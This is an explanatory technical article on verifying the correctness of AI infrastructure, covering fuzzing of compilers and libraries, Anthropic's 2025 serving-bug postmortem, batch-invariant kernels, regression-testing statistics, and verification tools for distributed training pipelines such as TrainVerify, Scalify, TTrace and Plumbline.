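Csmith's programs use only integers, so testers can require identical outputs. When fuzzing AI compilers, as when testing kernels, testers have to decide whether a difference is a bug or ordinary rounding.

Cano and colleagues write that even a 5% rate of false alarms makes a fuzzer useless, because engineers stop reading the reports. Many of their fuzzer's early false alarms came from invalid inputs. If a piece of a graph calculates √(x − 3), for example, a random x below 3 gives "not a number". The tool now works backwards from such operations to find a safe range for each input. It also imitates the chip's approximations of functions such as the exponential.

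To save time, the tool first compares each fused kernel with an unfused version on the same chip. It compares the kernel with a slower software reference only if that first comparison fails. If the fused and unfused versions share a fault, they agree and the tool never uses the reference.

The libraries that AI code calls have silent bugs too. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sort these bugs into nine types, such as wrong gradients and models that change when saved and reloaded. Eight of the nine types have no general oracle, meaning no general way to check whether a result is correct.

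The testing tool TransFuzz starts from an old bug report, looks for functions that do a similar job, and tests them for the same mistake. A language model writes an oracle for each test. One report described a PyTorch function that checks whether an NVIDIA GPU supports bfloat16. On a machine without a GPU, the function raised an error instead of returning false. TransFuzz used the report to generate a test for the equivalent function on another type of chip.

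TransFuzz found 79 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore, Huawei's AI library. The 31 silent ones were all in PyTorch, and 74% of them were more than three years old. Comparing CPU and GPU results, a common check, would have missed 96% of them. But TransFuzz also relies on a language model to judge whether each suspicious result is a bug, so it can dismiss a real bug or report correct behaviour as wrong.

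## Checking changes to serving code

A serving system can return bad answers even if all its kernels are correct. Each of its other parts has its own standard for what a change should preserve.

| Part | What it does | What a change should preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic batching | Groups requests as they arrive and regroups them as some finish | Each answer is independent of the other requests in the batch |
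| Attention cache | Stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them | The same output as recomputing everything |
| Sampling | Turns scores into probabilities and draws a token | Each token comes up as often as the settings imply |
| Speculative decoding | Has a small model guess several tokens, which the large model checks together | The output distribution of the large model alone |
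| Quantization | Stores weights or cached results in fewer bits | Task performance within an agreed margin |
| Routing | Chooses a machine for each request | The right model and settings, and equal quality on every type of chip |

In speculative decoding, for example, a small mistake can easily break one of these properties. Suppose the large model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, while the small model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The system accepts a token guessed by the small model with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the large and small models' probabilities for that token. It therefore always accepts B but accepts A only 75% of the time, so A comes up in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of cases. After a rejection, the system draws from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small model does, here only B. B therefore comes up in the 20% of cases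 where the small model guesses it and the 20% where A is rejected, which gives the correct total of 40%.

If a programmer made the system draw from the large model's full distribution after a rejection, A would come up 72% of the time. Every answer would still look normal, so no single answer could reveal the fault.

### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse for some users. Anthropic's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), does not attribute any of the faulty code to AI. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, so a change may need checking on all three.

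The first bug was in routing. From August 5, the router sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming context window of one million tokens. (The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load among servers made the problem worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. Far fewer requests were misrouted on other companies' platforms, with the share peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic fixed the routing logic on September 4 and finished deploying the fix on September 18.

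The second bug came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on August 25. A performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some of the code the models wrote had obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

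The third bug's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0, where the sampler should always choose that token. They added a workaround. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the XLA compiler carried out some operations in 32 bits, and this mismatch in precision caused the error.

In a simplified example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.401, which bfloat16 rounds to about 0.4004. One operation finds the maximum in 32 bits and gets 0.401. Another then searches the 16-bit values for a token with at least that probability and finds none, so the token disappears.

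In late August, the engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug in approximate top-k, a fast way to find the most likely tokens. The approximation should have made mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

This bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were enabled. The code that Anthropic sent to Google to demonstrate the fault worked correctly on a CPU. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It reversed the change on all three models, although it never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4. It then switched to exact top-k and moved more operations to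 32 bits, which made serving slightly slower.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Before the incidents, Anthropic checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and deployed them to small "canary" groups first. McAllister gives several reasons why these checks weren't enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer may not detect the mistake. The three bugs overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that could have helped them reproduce the faults. When complaints rose on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

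Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and by running quality checks continuously in production. It also added a test for unexpected characters and began building tools to investigate complaints without compromising privacy.

A similar incident in spring 2026 began in the software that manages Claude Code sessions, a layer above the serving code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change that should have cleared Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the change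 to review, along with the other code repositories it needed for context, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

### Why the same prompt can give different text

Faults in served text are hard to spot partly because a healthy system's output also varies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 distinct responses when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

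The same request can produce different results because the batch it runs in changes. When a server is busy, it processes more requests together, and many kernels then divide their sums differently. Engineers often blame threads that finish in an unpredictable order, but the kernels that generate text rarely use atomic additions, and repeating exactly the same batch normally gives exactly the same bits.

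*God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from an AI-written attention kernel. The kernel splits each request's cached tokens among several workers and calculates the number of splits from the batch size. In long conversations, a request gets 64 splits when it runs alone and 9 when it runs in a batch of eight. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the last bits of the result, which can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. Every later token may then differ too.

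A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same output bits whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab made a model's normalization, matrix multiplication and attention kernels batch-invariant by fixing the order of their additions. For attention, this means fixing the size of the pieces the cache is split into instead of the number of pieces, so a cache of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232, however busy the server is. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

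### The price of batch invariance

In a test with 1,000 requests to a smaller model, vLLM took 26 seconds with its normal kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant ones. A better attention kernel cut the 55 seconds to 42. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs determinism can also force its whole batch onto the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in one test.

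*CoRun* (2026) proposes padding each batch to a repeatable size. Most kernels then only have to be position-invariant, meaning that a request's output doesn't depend on its place in the batch or on the contents of the other places. This requirement is easier to meet, so the system can keep many of its fast kernels.

Even when every kernel is batch-invariant, results can change with batch size, because serving frameworks choose kernels and settings partly by batch size and two batch-invariant kernels can round the same sum differently. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang avoid this by allowing only one conservative kernel per operation. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the time per output token in these modes at 1.67 to 10.3 times normal.

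The Detent system analyses the code that selects kernels and finds the fewest values it must fix to keep the batch from influencing the choice, which is three for FlashAttention-3. It then looks for the fastest permitted settings for the expected traffic. With Detent, generating each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. The guarantee assumes that each kernel is itself batch-invariant, which Detent does not check. The settings are chosen for one kind of traffic, and using them for another can make serving up to about four times slower.

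AI-written kernels often lack batch invariance because the usual benchmarks don't require it. Bao and colleagues examined 83 published kernels to which the property applies and confirmed violations in 19 (23%). They added two checks to the loop in which an agent writes and improves a kernel. A static check looks for code that lets the batch size influence settings such as the number of splits. A dynamic check runs one request in several batches and compares the outputs bit for bit. Across three agent systems, the share of kernels that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept 91.8% of their average speedup.

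### From a statistical test to an exact one

Batch invariance makes regression testing much simpler. An engineer records the tokens and their probabilities for a set of prompts, installs the change, and replays the prompts under different loads. If the chips, kernels and random seeds are the same, every output should match bit for bit, and a single difference shows that the change affected the calculation.

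Without batch invariance, ordinary variation can hide a fault. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. At that rate, a comparison of two runs would show about three times as many harmless differences as differences caused by a fault that affects 0.8% of requests.

The exact test suits changes to schedulers, caches and routers, which shouldn't affect the model's arithmetic. It doesn't suit a faster kernel that adds numbers in a different order, or a move from GPUs to TPUs, because both legitimately change the output bits. It also can't show that the recorded answers were right. But running the same prompt at many batch sizes might have exposed the approximate top-k bug, which appeared only at some sizes.

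### Comparing distributions

When outputs don't have to match bit for bit, engineers can compare token probabilities instead of finished answers. They give the old and new systems the same fixed text and record the probabilities that each assigns to the next token at every position. The text has to be fixed because if each system generated its own, they would be predicting from different text after the first token that differed.

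A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln(P(t)/Q(t))

where P(t) and Q(t) are the old and new probabilities of token t. It is 0 if the distributions are identical. If two tokens go from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4, it is about 0.022. If the new system gives zero probability to a token that the old one could choose, it is infinite. A fault that drops the most likely token would therefore stand out immediately, provided the engineer records the probabilities after the top-k step.

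An average can still hide a rare fault. If 0.8% of requests have a divergence of 0.5 and the rest have none, the average is only 0.004. Engineers should also look at the largest values and at separate results for each model, chip and batch size.

The sampler needs its own test because it can draw tokens incorrectly even when the probabilities are right. An engineer can give it a fixed distribution and count how often it draws each token. If a token has a probability of 0.6, its share of 1,000 independent draws from a correct sampler will fall between about 57% and 63% in 95% of tests. The faulty speculative decoder, whose share was 72%, would clearly fail.

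### How many requests a test needs

Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as the routing bug did in its first weeks. If the engineer can recognize every faulty answer, the chance of missing the fault in n independent requests is 0.992ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 373.

Usually a faulty answer is not so easy to recognize. Suppose the model solves 80% of test problems normally and 40% when the fault strikes. The overall success rate falls from 80% to 79.68%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, an engineer needs about

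n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

problems for each version, where p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.7968. That comes to about 246,000. At the routing bug's peak of 16%, the success rate would fall to 73.6%, and about 680 problems would do. A benchmark with a thousand problems could therefore catch the fault at its worst and have almost no chance of catching it at the start.

An exact comparison brings the number back down to 373, because any difference identifies an affected request. Both calculations assume independent requests, but with sticky routing, 373 messages from ten users are closer to ten independent tests than to 373. The test requests also have to go through the production router, because requests sent straight to a healthy server would never trigger the fault.

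### Shadow traffic and staged rollout

Test prompts may not resemble what users send. With shadow traffic, the serving system also sends copies of real requests to the new version and compares the answers from both versions. Users see only the old version's answers. This tests the change on realistic request lengths, languages and batch sizes. It uses extra computing power, and privacy rules may limit what engineers can store or read. Comparing token probabilities automatically can help with privacy, because nobody has to read the text.

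In a staged rollout, the new version answers a small share of real requests, and engineers increase the share only if nothing goes wrong. Each stage has to last long enough to gather evidence. If a service handles 10 million requests a day and gives 1% to the new version, collecting 246,000 answers takes about two and a half days, and they then have to be scored. After the 2026 incident, Anthropic said it would use gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change stays at one stage for a while, for any change that might make Claude less capable.

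Anthropic's canary groups in 2025 show the limits of small rollouts. A small rollout can reveal a fault only if the measurements are sensitive enough, and some faults appear only under full load. A later change can also make an old fault worse, as the load-balancing change did 24 days after the routing bug began, so checks have to continue after the rollout is complete.

### Proofs for schedulers, parsers and memory managers

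Some parts of serving code do little or no floating-point arithmetic. A scheduler orders requests, a parser reads them, and a memory manager hands out blocks of the attention cache. Rounding doesn't complicate proofs about these parts, so ordinary formal verification applies.

For example, a memory manager can let requests that begin with the same text share a cache block, so it counts how many requests are using each block. A useful theorem is that the count is always right and that the manager never reuses a block until its count reaches 0. To prove it, an engineer or an agent shows that it holds at the start and that each operation preserves it. If an AI-written optimization forgot to increase the count when a second request joined, the proof would fail. In production, that mistake could let a new request overwrite a block that another request still needs.

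The largest demonstration of AI-written proofs about ordinary software is a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, while doing so, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

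The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each library has small test programs that pass an input to its functions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs show 239 of these programs exit normally on all inputs under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code).

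That would be a valuable guarantee for a parser that reads requests from strangers. But a parser that turned a temperature of 0.7 into 0.07 could still satisfy it, because the theorem doesn't cover whether the output is correct. The routing bug didn't crash anything either. Somebody could rule it out by specifying which servers may handle which requests, and then either proving that the router follows the rule or having each server reject requests that break it.

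The proofs also assume a model of Linux on RISC-V chips. Most AI servers use other processors, so their binaries would need new proofs. The test programs are single-threaded, whereas a serving system handles many requests at once. A memory manager that is correct for one thread can fail when two threads update the same count at the same time. If each thread adds 1 to a count of 1, both may read 1 and write 2, when the count should be 3.

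## Checking changes to training pipelines

A falling loss is weak evidence that a training pipeline is correct, although engineers usually judge a run by its loss. Almost any pipeline with roughly sensible gradients will lower the loss, including one that trains on the wrong tokens or updates only some of the weights.

When engineers fine-tune a model on conversations, the loss should count only the tokens the model has to learn to write, called supervised tokens, and skip the user's messages. Suppose two GPUs share a batch. GPU 0 holds short replies with 100 supervised tokens and an average loss of 2, and GPU 1 holds long replies with 300 supervised tokens and an average loss of 1. The correct loss is the total loss divided by the number of supervised tokens, (200 + 300) / 400 = 1.25. A faulty pipeline averages the two GPUs' averages instead, which gives 1.5.

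Every token should have a weight of 1/400 in the gradient, but the faulty pipeline gives tokens on GPU 0 a weight of 1/200 and those on GPU 1 a weight of 1/600. A token in a short reply therefore counts three times as much as one in a long reply. The loss still falls, because training pushes the model towards every correct token. A test in which both GPUs hold 200 supervised tokens would pass, since the two formulas then agree.

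*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists two similar bugs in how Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's widely used training framework, handles loss scaling. Developers and users needed months of discussion to pinpoint one of them, according to *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025).

When a fault does show in the loss curve, it can take hours to appear. Jiang and colleagues reproduced a bug that made the model look up the wrong vectors for some tokens. It took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, for the loss to differ by 3% from that of a correct run. They could see the difference because they had a correct run to compare with, which an engineer starting a new run does not have.

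### Splitting a model across GPUs

Many training faults come from parallelism, and large runs combine three kinds. Data parallelism gives each GPU a copy of the model and a different share of the batch. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices among GPUs, and pipeline parallelism gives each GPU different layers.

The GPUs then have to exchange partial results, most commonly through an all-reduce, which adds them up and gives each GPU the total. If two GPUs each compute half of a dot product and get 3 and 7, the all-reduce gives both of them 10. If a programmer leaves out the all-reduce, one GPU continues with 3 and the other with 7, and the program doesn't crash because the tensors still have the right shapes.

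Lu and colleagues searched the commit logs and issue pages of three training frameworks and found 79 bugs specific to parallelism. In 53 of them, the framework had split or transformed an operation incorrectly. Such bugs are hard to find with ordinary differential testing because the largest models don't fit on one GPU, so there is no full-size single-GPU run to compare with. Splitting the work also changes the order of additions, and the resulting rounding differences can hide a small fault.

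### TrainVerify

TrainVerify proves that a distributed training plan computes the same thing as the single-device model for every input. The plan describes one complete training step, including which GPU performs each operation and what the GPUs send one another. Like the equivalence checkers for kernels, TrainVerify works with real numbers, so rounding doesn't affect the proof.

1. **Build two graphs.** A training framework called nnScaler produces a plan for one GPU and a plan for many. Each is a graph of operations and the tensors that pass between them. TrainVerify adds the backward pass, the optimizer's update and metrics such as the size of the gradient, which such graphs often leave out.
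2. **Match the tensors.** For each tensor in the single-device graph, nnScaler's records state how to rebuild it from the pieces on different GPUs. The pieces may need joining or adding, or they may be identical copies.
3. **Divide the graphs into stages.** A stage ends at a tensor that has a known counterpart in the other graph. TrainVerify assumes that a stage's inputs match and proves that its outputs match too. The outputs of one stage are the inputs of the next, so the proofs join into one for the whole step.
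4. **Shrink the tensors.** TrainVerify replaces tensors of many thousands of numbers with the smallest ones that keep the same structure.
5. **Prove each stage.** It replaces the numbers with variables and uses the solver Z3 to check that both versions of the stage give the same result for all values.

Without step 3, the formulas for a deep model would be too long for a solver. Because the stages are separate, TrainVerify can also check many of them at once.

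Step 4 works because most operations in a language model repeat one formula in a regular pattern. For example, each entry of a matrix product is computed by multiplying a row by a column and adding up the results. Moving one place along the output always shifts the positions of the inputs by the same amount. Two neighbouring positions along each axis therefore determine the whole pattern, just as two points determine a straight line. Lu and colleagues prove that if two programs with this regular pattern agree on the small tensors for all values, they also agree on the large ones. Sums need a separate argument, which extends agreement on two terms to any number of terms.

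When TrainVerify shrinks tensors, it keeps at least two entries along the axis that a matrix product sums over. With only one entry, there would be nothing to add, and a missing addition would go unnoticed. Operations that don't follow a regular pattern, such as looking up a token's vector, need special treatment.

Lu and colleagues took 8 hours to verify a plan for training Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs, and 9 hours to verify one for training DeepSeek-V3 671B on 2,048 GPUs. The DeepSeek plan approximates DeepSeek's actual setup, because nnScaler could not express the original combination of parallelism. The checks ran on one machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory, which is little computing power compared with a training run that will occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks.

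TrainVerify also detected all 14 real bugs that the team reproduced in plans for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each in under a minute. It also found new faults in nnScaler. In one, some plans split a long text among GPUs but did not split the table of token positions, so each GPU treated its piece as the beginning of the text.

The guarantee covers the plan, but not the kernels and communication libraries that carry it out. It also doesn't cover faults in how a framework manages its memory buffers, such as updating only some of the stored gradients. nnScaler produces both graphs, so a mistake it makes while reading the model's code could appear in both and go undetected.

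Applying TrainVerify to other frameworks takes extra work. Megatron-LM, for example, has no ready-made graph or a record of how its tensors correspond. Each new operation also needs a symbolic version, although Lu and colleagues wrote 40 of these in 32 hours.

### Rewriting one graph into the other

*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou et al., 2025) describes Scalify, a tool that also compares a single-device graph with a distributed one but avoids most of the solver work. Scalify uses an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. For example, if one program contains x·(y + z) and the other contains x·y + x·z, Scalify applies a rewrite rule to put both in the same group. It keeps both forms because a later rule may need either one. If the outputs of the two programs are in the same group, the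 programs are equivalent.

Scalify also tracks how tensors relate to their pieces. If two matrices are split along the axis that their product sums over, a rule labels the product on each device as a partial sum, and another rule removes the label after an all-reduce. If the all-reduce is missing, the next operation receives a partial sum where it needs a complete tensor, and no rule applies. Scalify reports the first unverified operation whose inputs are all verified, along with the line of code it came from.

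Many distributed bugs involve tensors with the right shape but the wrong contents. For example, transposing a table with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) gives rows (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6). Reshaping it into three rows, with the numbers kept in reading order, gives (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). Both results have three rows and two columns, so both pass a shape check. One of Amazon's frameworks had a bug that mixed up two axes in this way, and Scalify detected it by tracking where each axis came from.

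Scalify detected 17 of 19 reproduced bugs and found five new ones in two Amazon frameworks. The two it missed arise outside the graph. Scalify is much faster than TrainVerify because it reuses its result whenever a layer repeats. It checked a graph for Llama 3.1 405B in under three minutes on a six-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days on that model, but Lu and colleagues measured 8 hours. Either time is hard to compare with Scalify's, because Scalify checked graphs for serving the model on 32 cores of Amazon's AI chips, with no backward pass or optimizer, whereas TrainVerify checked a full training step on 8,192 GPUs. Scalify's method should apply to training graphs too, but Zulkifli and colleagues did not test it on any, and Scalify does not yet support pipeline parallelism.

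Scalify's results also depend on hand-written rules. If a rule is missing, Scalify may fail to verify a correct graph, which wastes some of an engineer's time. A wrong rule is more dangerous because it could let a faulty graph pass.

### Comparing the numbers from one training step

TTrace runs the real code and compares its numbers with those of a trusted single-GPU reference program. It gives both programs the same weights and data, runs one training step, and records the values that enter and leave each part of the model, along with the gradients and updated weights. It then joins the pieces of each tensor that were split across GPUs and computes the relative error ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖ between each reference tensor A and its counterpart B, where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries.

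TTrace sets the tolerance by running the reference twice, the second time with inputs changed by about as much as one rounding error would change them. The differences between the two runs show how much harmless rounding errors grow by each layer. In a correct distributed run, the errors were about as large as a single bfloat16 rounding error, while in two buggy runs they reached about 100 times that size.

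One faulty layer can make every later layer look wrong. To find where an error starts, TTrace replaces each part's input with identical generated numbers in both programs, so an earlier mistake can't carry over.

TTrace needed only one training step and 54 seconds to find the bug that took 4,000 steps to show in the loss curve. It detected all 11 known bugs that Jiang and colleagues reproduced in Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library. It also found three new bugs, which NVIDIA confirmed. Adding TTrace to a Megatron-LM program takes fewer than ten lines of code, but engineers also have to describe how each tensor is split.

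| Tool | What it compares | Reproduced bugs caught | New bugs | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | Formulas for a full training step | 14 of 14 | Three kinds in nnScaler | Code that carries out the plan |
| Scalify | Graphs, using rewrite rules | 17 of 19 | 5 in Amazon's frameworks | Tested only on serving graphs |
| TTrace | Numbers from one training step | 11 of 11 | 3 in NVIDIA's software | Reference must fit on one device |

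An engineer who changes the parallelism code has good reason to use both TrainVerify and TTrace, because their weaknesses are nearly opposite. TrainVerify would miss a broken all-reduce function because it assumes that the function works, but TTrace could catch it by comparing the results with a reference. That reference has to fit on one device, so TTrace would miss a fault that appears only with thousands of GPUs, whereas TrainVerify can check the full-size plan. TTrace also tests only the data and settings of one step.

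### A reference for every stage

A training pipeline needs correct parallelism, but it also has to prepare the data, load the weights, save its progress and export the finished model correctly. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check all of these before a long run. The system compares each stage with a reference that the code under test did not produce.

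| Stage | Reference | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The model's official chat format and tokenizer | Every token and label matches |
| Loading | The original checkpoint and configuration | Exact match |
| Loss and optimizer | A recalculation in 32 or 64 bits | Exact, or within rounding |
| Gradients | The model's published code, run in float32 on a CPU | Relative error within four times the noise |
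| Resuming | The state at the moment of saving | Bitwise equality on every GPU |
| Export | The original checkpoint, after a step that changes nothing | Bitwise equality |
| Serving | The original checkpoint on the same serving software | The same behaviour |
| Whole run | The published training recipe | The run follows the recipe and stays stable |

Most stages have only one right output, so Plumbline can require an exact match. In one test, Plumbline fills every weight with "not a number" before loading a checkpoint, so any weight the loader skips is easy to see. To test the export, it trains for one step with a learning rate of 0. That step can't change the weights, so any difference in the exported model must come from the conversion.

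The loss check should catch the fault with two GPUs, because it recalculates the loss over all the supervised tokens and gets 1.25, while the pipeline reports 1.5. Where a tolerance might hide a fault, Plumbline also inserts that fault into a copy of the data, and the check passes only if it detects the inserted fault.

Gradients have no single right value, because rounding varies with the kernel and the way the GPUs split the work. Plumbline runs one step and compares the gradient g of each group of layers with the reference gradient:

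s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

It then measures two kinds of noise. F₁ is the difference between two runs of the unchanged training recipe. F₂ is the difference between running the reference in bfloat16 and in float32. The group fails if

s > 4 · max(F₁, F₂)

If F₁ is 0.2% and F₂ is 0.5%, for example, the limit is 2%.

The factor of 4 leaves a small margin. In runs without a known defect, s reached 3.44 times the larger noise level. Among steps that had a known defect and failed the check, the lowest value was 4.35. That minimum is weak evidence about missed defects, because any defect that stayed below 4 would have passed and been excluded from that group.

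A large error in a few weights can also go undetected in a large group. Suppose a fault multiplies some of the gradients by 8, so each is off by seven times its correct value. If the correct norm of those gradients is only 0.1% of the whole group's, s is 0.7%, and the group passes a 2% limit. Smaller groups would make such a fault easier to catch.

AI agents choose which checks to run and look for the causes of failures. They can't change the rules for passing a check within a version of the system, so an agent can't loosen a tolerance to make one pass. A human reviewer approves the plan and confirms each problem.

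### The 61 problems

In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues applied Plumbline to 13 combinations of five newly released models and three training frameworks. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. They count one cause in one framework as one problem, so the same mistake in two frameworks counts twice. The problems fall into seven patterns.

| Pattern | Problems (silent) | Example |
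|---|---|---|
| Wrong tokens or supervised positions | 12 (11) | The loss skipped the token that ends a reply, so the model did not learn to stop |
| Layers that fail under some form of parallelism, packing or kernel | 14 (6) | Some weights received 8 times their correct gradient |
| Failures at certain sequence lengths | 9 (1) | A run with a 67,877-token text ran out of memory at step 2 |
| Lost or wrong optimizer updates | 7 (4) | 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same |
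| Wrong state after resuming | 5 (5) | The optimizer lost count of its steps |
| Checkpoints altered by conversion | 10 (5) | The loader swapped the rows and columns of some matrices |
| Runs on several machines that hang or fail to start | 4 (0) | One GPU waited forever for an exchange to finish |

The updates were lost to rounding, which is also why the bfloat16 counter stops at 256. The run stored its weights in bfloat16 and used a learning rate of 0.000005, and the optimizer typically changes a weight by about the learning rate. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. The update is less than a tenth of that gap, so the weight rounds back to its old value. Keeping a second copy of the weights in float32 avoids this.

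A falling loss doesn't prove that a training run is correct, as the swapped matrices show. The matrices were square, so swapping their rows and columns left their shapes unchanged. The run started with a loss of 17.08, instead of the 1.48 a correctly loaded model would have had. The loss then fell, and the run passed Plumbline's whole-run check, which tests whether training is stable but doesn't check the value of the loss. An engineer who knew what starting loss to expect would have noticed the problem immediately.

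At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed their whole-run checks. Comparing individual stages with a reference was the first method to find 29 of the 32, while whole-run checks were first to find only one. Whole-run checks did much better on the 29 visible failures, finding 20 of them, including nearly all of those that depended on sequence length. Pipelines therefore need both short tests of each stage and longer runs on realistic data.

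Comparing losses can catch faults like the optimizer's lost step count, provided someone has measured how much the loss normally varies between repeated runs. The resumed run's loss differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7%. Repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%, so even a difference of 0.1% would have been suspicious.

Twenty-seven of the 61 causes were in software that the frameworks depend on. An engineer can therefore break a pipeline just by updating a library. Rerunning the same checks after each update would catch many of these faults.

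Plumbline needs a trusted reference for each check. One of the five models had no published implementation that the gradient check could use, so Wen and colleagues did not judge its layers. If a framework uses the published code itself, a bug in that code appears on both sides of the comparison, and the check misses it. The gradient check also uses only a model's first few layers, to keep the test small. Wen and colleagues do not report how many problems Plumbline missed, because counting them would require a set of faults known in advance.

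### Rules learned from healthy runs

An engineer without a matching reference can still look for signs of trouble. TrainCheck, a research tool from 2025, records the function calls and variables in pipelines known to work, finds rules that always hold in them, and checks a new run against those rules. One such rule might be that a program clears the old gradients before calculating new ones. If a programmer forgets to clear them, each step also includes the gradients from every step before it. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) reports that TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step.

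Learned rules suit changes that are not meant to alter the structure of training. They work less well for changes that are, because a new training method may break an old rule without being wrong. The tool may also learn a fault as a rule if every example contains it.

Gwardys's own tool, torchtest2, applies 18 checks to a model and one batch of data, usually in about a second, and needs no example runs. One check replaces an example in the batch with a copy of another and tests whether the outputs for the remaining examples stay the same. If they change, the model is mixing information between examples that should be separate.

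Gwardys tested torchtest2 on 191 models from families not used in its development. It detected 78% of the faults he had inserted. A commonly recommended check, that a model can learn a single batch perfectly, caught 22%. Most of the inserted faults don't stop the loss from falling.

The results were different for real errors. TrainCheck's developers published a set of 18 silent training errors, and Gwardys judged that testing the model alone could not catch 15 of them. These 15 included data lost in transfers between GPUs, compiler bugs, random seeds set wrongly in the data loader, and a training loop that never cleared its gradients. He reproduced two of the other three, and torchtest2 gave a warning for both.

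Those 18 errors may not be typical, since TrainCheck's developers were mainly interested in errors that arise during training. But a small collection of PyTorch bugs from the programming site Stack Overflow shows a similar pattern, with six of nine silent bugs outside the model. An AI agent that changes a training pipeline and tests only the model's code will probably miss most of the errors that matter.

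### When training and serving code disagree

Reinforcement learning adds a fault that neither the training code nor the serving code has by itself, because it comes from a mismatch between them. The standard calculation assumes that the answers were sampled from the probabilities the training code computes. In practice, the serving code often generates the answers, and because it uses different kernels, it can give the same token a different probability even with identical weights.

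For example, suppose the training code gives two possible tokens, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each, while the serving code gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Both tokens earn a reward of 1, so training should not favor either. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each A raises the score of A by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and each B lowers it by the same amount. These changes would cancel if A came up half the time. But the serving code produces A 60% of the time, so the average change is proportional to 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, and training makes A more likely even though it earns the same reward as B.

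The usual correction multiplies each update by p/q, where p is the training code's probability for the token and q is the serving code's. Here the factors are 0.5/0.6 for A and 0.5/0.4 for B, so the average becomes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The serving code has to record the probability it used, after any changes from settings such as temperature or top-k.

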